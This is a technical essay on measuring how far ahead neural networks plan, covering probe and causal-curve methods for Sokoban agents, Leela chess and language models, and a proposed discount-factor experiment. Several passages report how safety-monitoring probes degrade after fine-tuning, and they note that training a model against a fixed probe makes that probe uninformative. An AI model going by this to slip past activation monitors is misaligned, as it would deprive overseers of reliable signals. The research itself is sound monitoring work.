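Suppose a network represents a future push as the activations (1, 0) and no push as (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. After more training, the network represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1). The activations still distinguish a push from no push, but the old probe scores both as 0.

Updating a model can make existing probes less accurate, although the best evidence for this comes from safety monitoring, not planning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect things like harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models and tested the old probes. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, with 0.5 being chance. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the tested combinations lost at least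 0.05, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, at most 3.3% did. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the models had mostly kept the information in a different form.

Fragility also varied with what the probe detected. The score fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes of personal information but in only 8% for probes of refusals, even though some of the updates specifically trained refusals. If probes for near and distant moves differed in the same way, old probes could falsely indicate a loss of distant planning.

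Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that drift reduced the accuracy of probes on a model still in training to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the information stayed intact.

The simplest solution is to train new probes at every checkpoint. Realignment takes less work and needs no labels. The researcher runs the old and new networks on the same inputs, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This restored the probes in all nine of Dingeto's cases and repaired all 111 failing combinations in a targeted test by Duan. However, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) notes that a repair in Duan's test counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost score or brought the score above 0.70. A researcher tracking gradual changes in planning depth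 would need a much closer match.

Realignment could also hide a loss of lookahead. If a network stopped representing its distant moves but still represented the board, the fitted map might learn to predict the old plan from the board. The old probe would then decode a plan that the network no longer represents. New probes can give the same false result, so both kinds of probe need a present-state control.

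If new probes fail too, it's more likely that the information is gone. In a case Dingeto describes, a model was trained to make its activations resemble a reconstruction of themselves, and new probes also lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before. The lost information concerned details of the text, not future actions, but the case shows that training can erase information from a network's activations without affecting its usual score.

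New linear probes don't help if the plan has moved to a layer or position the researcher isn't probing, or if the labels no longer match the plan's format. A Sokoban agent might switch from storing its plan by location on the board to storing it as a list of actions, or a language model might move rhyme information to a different token. Researchers can guard against this by probing several layers and positions with more than one set of labels. More powerful probes can also detect plans stored nonlinearly, but they are more likely to compute the future moves themselves.

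A fixed accuracy cut-off can also make measured depth fall when probe accuracy drops equally at every distance. Suppose a researcher defines readable depth as the greatest distance at which a probe is at least 60% accurate, and accuracy is 90% minus 3 percentage points per step. The depth is then 10 steps. If noisier activations lower accuracy by 9 points at every distance, the measured depth drops to 7. Comparing the whole accuracy curves would show that the drop was uniform, but not whether the extra noise also affects the network's choices.

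If developers train a network to satisfy a probe, the probe may stop being informative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that this happened with a probe that stayed fixed during training.

### When a good heuristic replaces lookahead

Sometimes a probe correctly detects that a network's lookahead has shrunk, but the network performs just as well as before. In one Sokoban trap, for example, a box on a near target blocks the corridor to another box. At first, an agent might avoid the trap by representing the later pushes through the corridor. After thousands of such levels, it might learn a rule to leave any target in a corridor's mouth until last. The rule leads to the same first push, but the agent no longer needs to represent the later ones.

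This is a false alarm if developers only want to know whether the agent still solves levels, but the alarm may be justified if they want to know whether it will cope with unfamiliar ones, because the rule could fail where lookahead would have worked. The decline in how much thinking time helps on medium Sokoban levels may have an equally harmless explanation.

A depth-graded test can help if its levels make the likely shortcuts fail, for example by placing the target at the corridor's entrance, where the agent has to fill it first. A rule-based agent should do worse than earlier checkpoints on those levels. But the designer has to guess the shortcut in advance, and a network with many shortcuts may still pass.

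### A readable plan can be a bad plan

Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both took their labels from what the agent went on to do. This creates a different problem, because a probe scores as well for decoding a bad plan as a good one if the agent follows it.

An extremely short-sighted agent in the corridor trap pushes the near box onto its target, blocks the corridor and never moves another box. The correct labels for box pushes are one push at the near box and "never" everywhere else. A probe could read this plan perfectly and get a perfect score. A probe would score lower on an earlier checkpoint that planned twenty pushes and later changed two of them, even though that checkpoint looked much further ahead.

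Real agents make milder versions of this mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved only when given six thinking steps. Without the extra time, it placed the first box about four steps too early. A probe that found this early push in the agent's activations would count as correct.

Researchers have to report a probe's accuracy together with plan length, but length isn't enough, since a long plan can also lead to a dead end. In Sokoban, a researcher could carry out the decoded pushes in a simulator and check whether they solve the level. But this test would penalise small gaps too harshly. Bush and colleagues show a plan that connects boxes to targets but lacks one necessary arrow. The simulated plan would fail there, while the agent might fill the gap before reaching that square.

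The chess experiments take their labels from the best line of play, so a network gets no credit for representing only a greedy capture. But it also gets no credit for looking far ahead along a losing line, so these labels do not separate how far a network looks ahead from how well it plays. This was partly why Jenner and colleagues used only solved puzzles, although the forgotten puzzles show that a network can represent the best line and still play a different move.

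Using both kinds of labels on the same positions can separate some of these cases:

| Probe for what the network later does | Probe for the best line | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The network represents a good plan and follows it |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The network represents a poor plan and follows it |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The network represents a good plan but doesn't follow it |
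| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The plan is missing, unstable or in a format the probes can't read |

Taking a probe's labels from the best line of play works best on puzzles with only one solution. Many Sokoban levels have several, and an agent that takes a different but equally good route would seem to be planning badly. These labels also require a solver, which exists for chess and Sokoban but not for most of what language models do.

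### Planning outside the activations

A system can also plan outside the network. Leela's network gets every forgotten puzzle wrong by itself, but it normally plays with a search program. Sandmann and colleagues varied the number of positions the search could examine and counted how often the engine then played the correct first move. They also tested a version that takes its move preferences from layer 13 instead of the final layer.

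| Search budget | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, preferences from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it tries the sacrifice and then evaluates the resulting position, which the value head usually scores as winning. With a large search budget, the late preference for safe moves has little effect.

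A developer who tested only the full engine could miss a large drop in the network's own foresight, at least until someone ran the engine with less search. A probe might also detect a worrying drop in the network's foresight even though the engine plays as well as ever. Testing at several search budgets, including zero, distinguishes that foresight from the contribution of search. The results at zero search are weak evidence about safety or usefulness if nobody ever runs the system that way.

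Language models can move planning into written reasoning, where they can draft a plan and correct it before answering. Their activations before the first written word might contain almost nothing about the eventual answer. If training encouraged longer reasoning, a probe of those activations could show planning depth falling while the model was planning further ahead. The Sokoban agent does something similar on a small scale when it walks in circles while extending its plan.

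Sandmann and colleagues compare the training of reasoning models to Leela's, because both teach a network to reproduce what a search found. But they note that Leela's search can correct a bad initial assessment by evaluating the positions that follow, while a reasoning model usually learns from complete attempts that it has sampled itself. If its preferences keep it from ever sampling a correct attempt, it gets no reward to learn from. They suggest that an override like Leela's could therefore persist in a reasoning model, but they haven't tested this.

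Probing later, just before the answer, doesn't solve the problem. By then the model may have written out its plan, and a probe could succeed because the activations reflect that text. A control probe that receives only the text would show how much the activations add. The researcher can also compare the model's performance with and without written reasoning. But a model trained to reason in writing may do badly without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar, and when it does write, it may still do part of its planning without writing it down.

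## Turning the measurements into a check

A researcher with probe scores and intervention results for a series of checkpoints still needs a rule for deciding whether planning depth has fallen. A reasonable rule combines two curves. One shows how well a probe can read each future step, and the other shows how much the present choice depends on that step.

### Two curves and a threshold

Let $d$ be a distance into the future, counted in moves, box pushes or words. The readable curve is $\Delta(d)$, the accuracy of a probe on the activations minus the accuracy of the present-state control. For the causal curve, $C(d)$, the researcher disturbs the representation of step $d$ and records how often the present choice changes. $C(d)$ is that share of positions minus the share in which an equally strong disturbance elsewhere changes the choice. Measured depth is the largest distance at which both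 curves reach a threshold:

$$D = \max\{d : \Delta(d) \ge \theta_\Delta \ \text{and}\ C(d) \ge \theta_C\}$$

Each condition excludes cases that the other allows. In Cruz's chess experiments, probes could read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares involved had no clear effect, so those moves would meet only the first condition. A square that stores only facts about the present board could meet the second, because patching it may well change the network's move.

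The causal curve has to show the effect on the present choice. The Sokoban edits of Taufeeque and colleagues give $C$ only for the nearest step. A full curve would require editing the network's representations of pushes 5, 10 or 20 steps away and measuring the effect on the next push.

Both curves also depend on the layer. Cruz's probes lost much of their accuracy in the network's last layer, probably because the output at that point depends only on the next move. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, editing the agent's planned step into the corridor worked well in layer 2, but editing the planned push of the near box worked no better there than a random edit. In layer 3, editing the push worked better than editing the step. A researcher should therefore measure every layer, choose the best one on one set of puzzles and report results from another set.

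Because the rule takes the largest distance that passes, a single false positive at a large distance can inflate the depth. Suppose a network represents nothing beyond the fifth step, and the researcher tests ten further distances with a 5% chance of a false positive at each. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. If both curves have to pass and their errors are independent, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

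The threshold can also turn a small change in accuracy into a large change in measured depth. If excess accuracy at the seventh move falls from 0.11 to 0.09, a threshold of 0.10 lowers the measured depth from 7 to 5. The researcher should fix the threshold before looking at later checkpoints, set it well above the noise, and publish the full accuracy curves alongside the measured depth.

The noise depends mostly on the number of test items. Ma and Rui scored their probes for ordinary text on about 21,000 predictions per distance, which gave a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Their couplet probes had 200 test items, for which the margin can reach 7 points. Predictions from the same text or the same game are not independent, so the true margin is wider than one calculated from the number of items alone. For their patching results, Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs of prompts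 instead of single completions, and a researcher comparing checkpoints could do the same with whole puzzles or episodes.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues could not get a clear answer from probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained a model with 0.3 billion parameters on sentences from a formal grammar. For each distance ahead, they then trained a small two-layer network to predict the token at that distance from everything the model had computed before its first output. These probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Probes that predicted the model's later activations instead had about the same error at every distance.

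They argue that a probe's error depends on how hard the target is to predict as well as on how much information the activations hold. For example, let $X$ be a random number between 0 and 10. One target is always 0, and the other equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that receives $X$ predicts the first target perfectly, although $X$ contains no information about it, and makes large errors on the second, which $X$ helps to predict. Subtracting a control's score corrects for this in the example, since a control that never sees $X$ would also predict the constant perfectly. The subtraction doesn't help when a probe is too weak to read high-dimensional activations.

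Their alternative is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they always match, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, it is 0.

Activations contain too many numbers to estimate these probabilities directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a compression network to replace each set of activations with one code from a short list, chosen so that a second network could roughly reconstruct the activations from it. They replaced all the activations the model computed on the prompt before the final layer with one of 256 codes, and the final-layer activations behind each later token with one of 64. They then counted how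 often each pair of codes occurred together.

In the grammar task, the information that the prompt's code carried about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the other task, the model had to find a path through a graph. When the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code carried more information about the second node than about the first. This is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal. When there were four nodes in between, the information stayed high throughout. The same architecture therefore had a longer horizon on the graph task than on the grammar task, so a checkpoint's measured depth means little unless the researcher names the task.

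The graphs also contained a second correct route and at least one false one. In the models trained on next-token prediction, the prompt's code for short paths carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about a false one. For long paths, it carried 1.45 times as much. Scoring a probe only against the route the model eventually writes would count the other correct route as an error and could understate how far ahead the model had planned.

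To check the method, the researchers built artificial data with known mutual information. Their estimates ranked the cases correctly, even when each underlying value corresponded to 16 unrelated pieces of text.

As a check on training, however, the method can miss a loss of information. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each curve by its own highest point, which hides any loss that is proportionally the same at every distance. If the information at three distances halves from 2, 1 and 0.5 bits to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 bits, the curve stays the same. The raw values are hard to compare too, because they depend on the compression network and the number of samples. With 256 and 64 codes, chance coincidences inflate the estimate by roughly 0.12 bits at 100,000 samples and by about ten times as much at 10,000.

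Mutual information also needs a present-state control. A language model can draw on the prompt throughout generation, so the code for the prompt and the code for a later token can share information merely because both reflect the same fact about the prompt. The measure doesn't show that the information affects the model's choices. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. Mutual information could replace the readable curve where probes fail, but the researcher would still need the causal curve.

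### Before what, exactly?

A probe might give a warning before ordinary scores fall, before scores on depth-graded tests fall, or before the system fails in use, and these are very different results.

It is fairly easy to find a better measure of planning depth than ordinary test scores, because many ordinary tests contain few items that need foresight. Between 500 million and 2 billion training steps, the Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues improved from 97.9% to 99.3% on the ordinary test levels and from 66.6% to 76.6% on the medium ones. If later training reversed these gains, the score would fall by only 1.4 percentage points on the ordinary levels, compared with 10 on the medium ones.

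In practice, the most important thing a check can do is warn of a failure before it happens in use, but any test that developers run before release can do that, even without a probe. Whether the probe is worth using depends on how it compares with depth-graded tests, which need no access to activations and take much less work to run.

There is a logical limit on how far a probe's results can change before behaviour does. In the chess puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 prepares a rook's mate on h4, while on the altered board a piece on h6 blocks the mate. An earlier checkpoint plays the sacrifice on the first board and something else on the second. If a later checkpoint no longer uses any information about the rook's move, and nothing else in the network distinguishes the two boards, it must give the same answer on both, so its answer on at least one of them has already changed.

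The network could avoid this by learning a shortcut, such as never sacrificing when a piece stands on h6. Its answers on these two boards might then stay the same, and the difference would appear only on boards the shortcut doesn't cover. If the shortcut covered every board, there would be no failure to warn about.

So when future information loses its influence on the output and a probe seems to detect this before behaviour changes, one of three things must explain the probe's lead. The behaviour may have changed on inputs that nobody tested. The network may still favour the right answer, but by a smaller margin. Or the test may be too coarse to detect a change that has already happened.

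The weakening preference is the most promising of these because it can last a while. Suppose the log odds of the correct move start at 3 and fall by 0.5 at every checkpoint. The move's probability falls from 95% to 92%, then 88%, and drops below 50% only after the sixth checkpoint. A test that records only the chosen move would miss the decline for most of that time. But the log odds are an output, so anyone who can run the network can record them on deep puzzles without training a probe. A fair evaluation should therefore compare the probe with a graded test that records probabilities as well as right and wrong answers.

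*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives an example of a coarse test, although it concerns refusals and not planning. In three language models, the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 2–3% throughout fine-tuning, while a measure of the shape of their activations changed substantially. The models' next-token probabilities also changed from one checkpoint to the next, so their behaviour was changing in ways the refusal rate didn't capture. The fastest internal change came no later than the fastest change in the probabilities, and in several cases slightly earlier. Most of its apparent lead over the refusal rate arose because the refusal rate was too coarse to show the earlier changes in behaviour.

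An average over many outputs can be just as crude. Bangera and Gupta cite a finding that reinforcement learning barely changes a language model's probabilities at most tokens but changes them a lot at a few. If the tokens where the model has to look ahead are among those few, an average over all tokens would hide the change.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares two checkpoints of a chess network, using a threshold of 0.10 for excess probe accuracy. The same moves pass the probe and causal tests.

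| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Excess probe accuracy, 3rd move | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Excess probe accuracy, 5th move | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Excess probe accuracy, 7th move | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Measured depth | 7 | 5 |
| Ordinary score, 1,000 items | 81% | 80% |
| Score on seven-move puzzles, 200 items | 40% | 28% |

The ordinary score is too noisy to show the change. With 1,000 items at each checkpoint, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily be due to chance. The researcher would need about 12,000 items per checkpoint to reduce the margin to one point. If 8% of the ordinary items are seven-move puzzles, the loss on those puzzles accounts for the whole drop.

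The loss does show in the seven-move puzzles, where the score fell by 12 points, more than the margin of error of about 9 points for 200 items. The researcher could have found it by running those 200 puzzles, without training any probes or patching any activations. The probe gave a warning before the ordinary score moved noticeably, but the seven-move puzzles gave the same warning at the same checkpoint.

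The probe would detect a smaller change before the behavioural test did. Suppose a checkpoint between these two had an excess accuracy of 0.09 at the seventh move and solved 36% of the seven-move puzzles. The measured depth would already be 5, but a four-point drop on 200 puzzles is well within the margin of error. With 2,000 puzzles, the margin would be about 3 points, and the behavioural test would detect the drop too. The probe would therefore be earlier only because the behavioural test used so few puzzles.

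Long chess puzzles are rare, so it isn't always possible to add more. The shortage also affects the probe, which needs the same puzzles for training and testing. Sokoban is more favourable to probes. An attempt at a level gives a behavioural test one result, solved or failed, while a 30-step episode on an eight-by-eight board gives a probe 1,920 predictions to make, one for each square at each step. Many of these predictions nearly duplicate each other, but together they can still contain much more information than one pass or fail.

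The result also depends on the threshold. Applied to the same curves, other thresholds would give:

| Threshold | Depth at earlier checkpoint | Depth at later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 3 |

Excess accuracy at the fifth move fell from 0.50 to 0.30, but two of the four thresholds do not detect this loss. It is easy to see in the full curves.

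### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would shorten a network's horizon during training and then track both its plans and its behaviour. Sokoban is the best place to try this because Taufeeque and colleagues have published their agent and training code, and the agent has only 1.29 million parameters.

The experiment would start with several agents trained in the usual way, with a discount factor of 0.97, for about 1 billion of the full 2 billion steps. At that point, the published agent solved 70.4% of medium levels. The researcher would make several copies of each agent and continue training each copy under a different condition. Copies of the same agent would share a training history, so later differences between them would come from the new conditions or from chance.

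The timing of the switch matters because the training recipe gradually reduces the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. The rate falls to half its starting value midway through training and to 1% by the end. An agent switched near the end might keep its lookahead only because its weights had almost stopped changing.

The size of the switch matters too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) suggests that agents do worse once the horizon, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is shorter than the episode. The median solution to an ordinary Sokoban training level takes 30 steps. A discount factor of 0.97 gives a horizon of about 33 steps, just long enough to cover that solution, while 0.9 gives only 10.

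A smaller change might leave the best action the same. In one of the small environments of Samiei and colleagues, the preferred branch changes only when $\gamma$ crosses 0.5, so going from 0.97 to 0.9 would make no difference there. In the Sokoban example of a hasty push worth 1 and a patient route worth 10 after 30 steps, the two are equal when $10\gamma^{30} = 1$, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.926$. The objective favours patience above that value and haste below it. This suggests five conditions:

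| Condition after the switch | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ stays at 0.97 | Shows how much the measurements vary without a switch |
| $\gamma$ falls to 0.9 | Makes hasty pushes pay on typical levels |
| $\gamma$ falls to 0.95 | Shortens the horizon but still favours patience on typical levels |
| $\gamma$ rises to 0.99 | Disturbs training in a similar way without shortening the horizon |
| $\gamma$ stays at 0.97, but the board's colours change | Changes the activations without changing the incentive to plan |

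The conditions that don't shorten the horizon test for false alarms. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) shows why they are necessary. The researchers trained an image-recognition network normally for two epochs (passes through the data), then changed its training in various ways and compared each run with an undisturbed one. When the change acted gradually, a measure of the network's activations departed from the undisturbed run about eight epochs before a measure of performance did. But performance later improved in one of these runs, so the early signal detected a change without showing whether it was harmful.

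After the switch, the researcher would save checkpoints often at first and less often later, since nobody knows how quickly the network's plans would change. At every checkpoint, they would train new probes on the same number of examples, with a present-state control, and edit distant parts of the plan to measure the causal curve.

The agent's path channels, labelled before the switch, could provide another curve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these channels predict moves at each distance. If both the new probes and the channels became worse at predicting distant moves, a badly trained probe would be an unlikely explanation. If only the channels became worse, the agent might have moved its plan elsewhere in the network.

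The probes would have to compete with several behavioural tests:

- **Depth-graded levels.** Corridor traps work well because the researcher can choose the length of the corridor. The solutions that Taufeeque and colleagues published for the standard levels make it possible to sort those by length too, though a long solution may consist mostly of walking and need little foresight.
- **The benefit of thinking time.** The researcher would record the share of failures that extra thinking steps correct. Thinking helps most on levels with long solutions, so this should be measured separately for short and long ones.
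- **The probability of the hasty push.** On trap levels, this could start to rise before the agent actually makes the mistake.

All of these tests should give the agent the same thinking time at every checkpoint. That time has to be long enough for the agent to solve most corridor levels before the switch, since otherwise its solve rate would already be too low for the test to show a decline.

The main outcome is lead time, the number of training steps between the probe's alarm and the first alarm from any behavioural test. The researcher has to set the alarms so that they all go off equally often in the runs that don't shorten the horizon. Otherwise, one alarm will come first simply because it is more sensitive.

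Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 50 checkpoints has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 92% of runs will have at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about 11%, but delays every genuine warning by one checkpoint.

A convincing result would also take many runs. *Feature Lottery?* had only one run per condition, chose its thresholds after seeing the data, and says that its lead times need testing on more runs before anyone relies on them. If a probe gave no false alarms in five undisturbed runs, its underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. With 20 such runs, the upper limit would be 14%, and that many runs is practical for an agent as small as the Sokoban one.

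If the probe gave a warning well before every behavioural test, at the same false-alarm rate, that would be good evidence for using it. If the warnings came at the same time, the behavioural tests would be preferable because they need fewer resources. If behaviour changed before the probe gave a warning, the agent had probably stopped using its distant plans while still representing them. In that case the causal curve should fall before the readable one, which the researcher could check in the same data.

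It's also possible that the agents given a discount factor of 0.9 would keep their lookahead for the rest of training. There would then be no loss to detect and no lead time to measure, but the result would still be useful, because it would mean that shortening the horizon late in training does less damage than we might fear.

### What would carry over to language models

The design would carry over to language models almost unchanged. A researcher could copy a model partway through its training, continue training one copy with the original horizon and another with a shorter one, and compare probes with graded tests at equal false-alarm rates. The researcher would probably have to shorten the horizon with something other than a discount factor, such as a lower cap on the number of turns or rewards for intermediate steps.

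The Sokoban numbers would not apply to a language model. A lead time of 20 million steps in Sokoban does not predict how many updates a language model would take to lose a plan, or whether it would first lose its representation of the plan or its use of it. Distances in steps and tokens aren't comparable either. A step in Sokoban is one action, while a token may be part of a word whose ending is already obvious, so looking eight tokens ahead might involve one decision or none.

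Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring a language model's planning depth. Judging by Ma and Rui's control probes, a readable curve for such text would reach zero within about eight tokens, whether or not the model can plan when a task requires it. The researcher needs tasks with a known distance to the planned word or step, such as couplets, graphs with paths of different lengths, or sentences that must end on a given word.

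The causal curve would be the hardest part of the check to pass. At the line break of a couplet, the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models would all count as having a plan about eight tokens long based on the readable curve alone, but only Gemma-3-27B would if the check used both curves. Even that model might fail the full test, because $C(d)$ requires an effect on the word the model is writing now, and Ma and Rui measured only the effect on the rhyme.

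Hanna and Ameisen found that as Qwen-3 models get larger, their ability to steer towards a planned word improves faster than their ability to prepare for it in the words that come before. If these abilities can also decline separately, a language model could stop preparing for its rhymes and still produce them, and a check that counted only successful rhymes would miss the loss.

Sokoban also has a best route that a solver can find and a clear test of success, which most language tasks lack. Nobody can compute the best continuation of an essay or a negotiation, for example. The Sokoban agent's plan has a fixed place on the board, whereas a language model may keep its plan at any token or write it out in its reasoning. A model can also plan on one kind of task and improvise on another, so a developer would need a separate pair of curves for every kind of task where a loss of foresight would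 matter.
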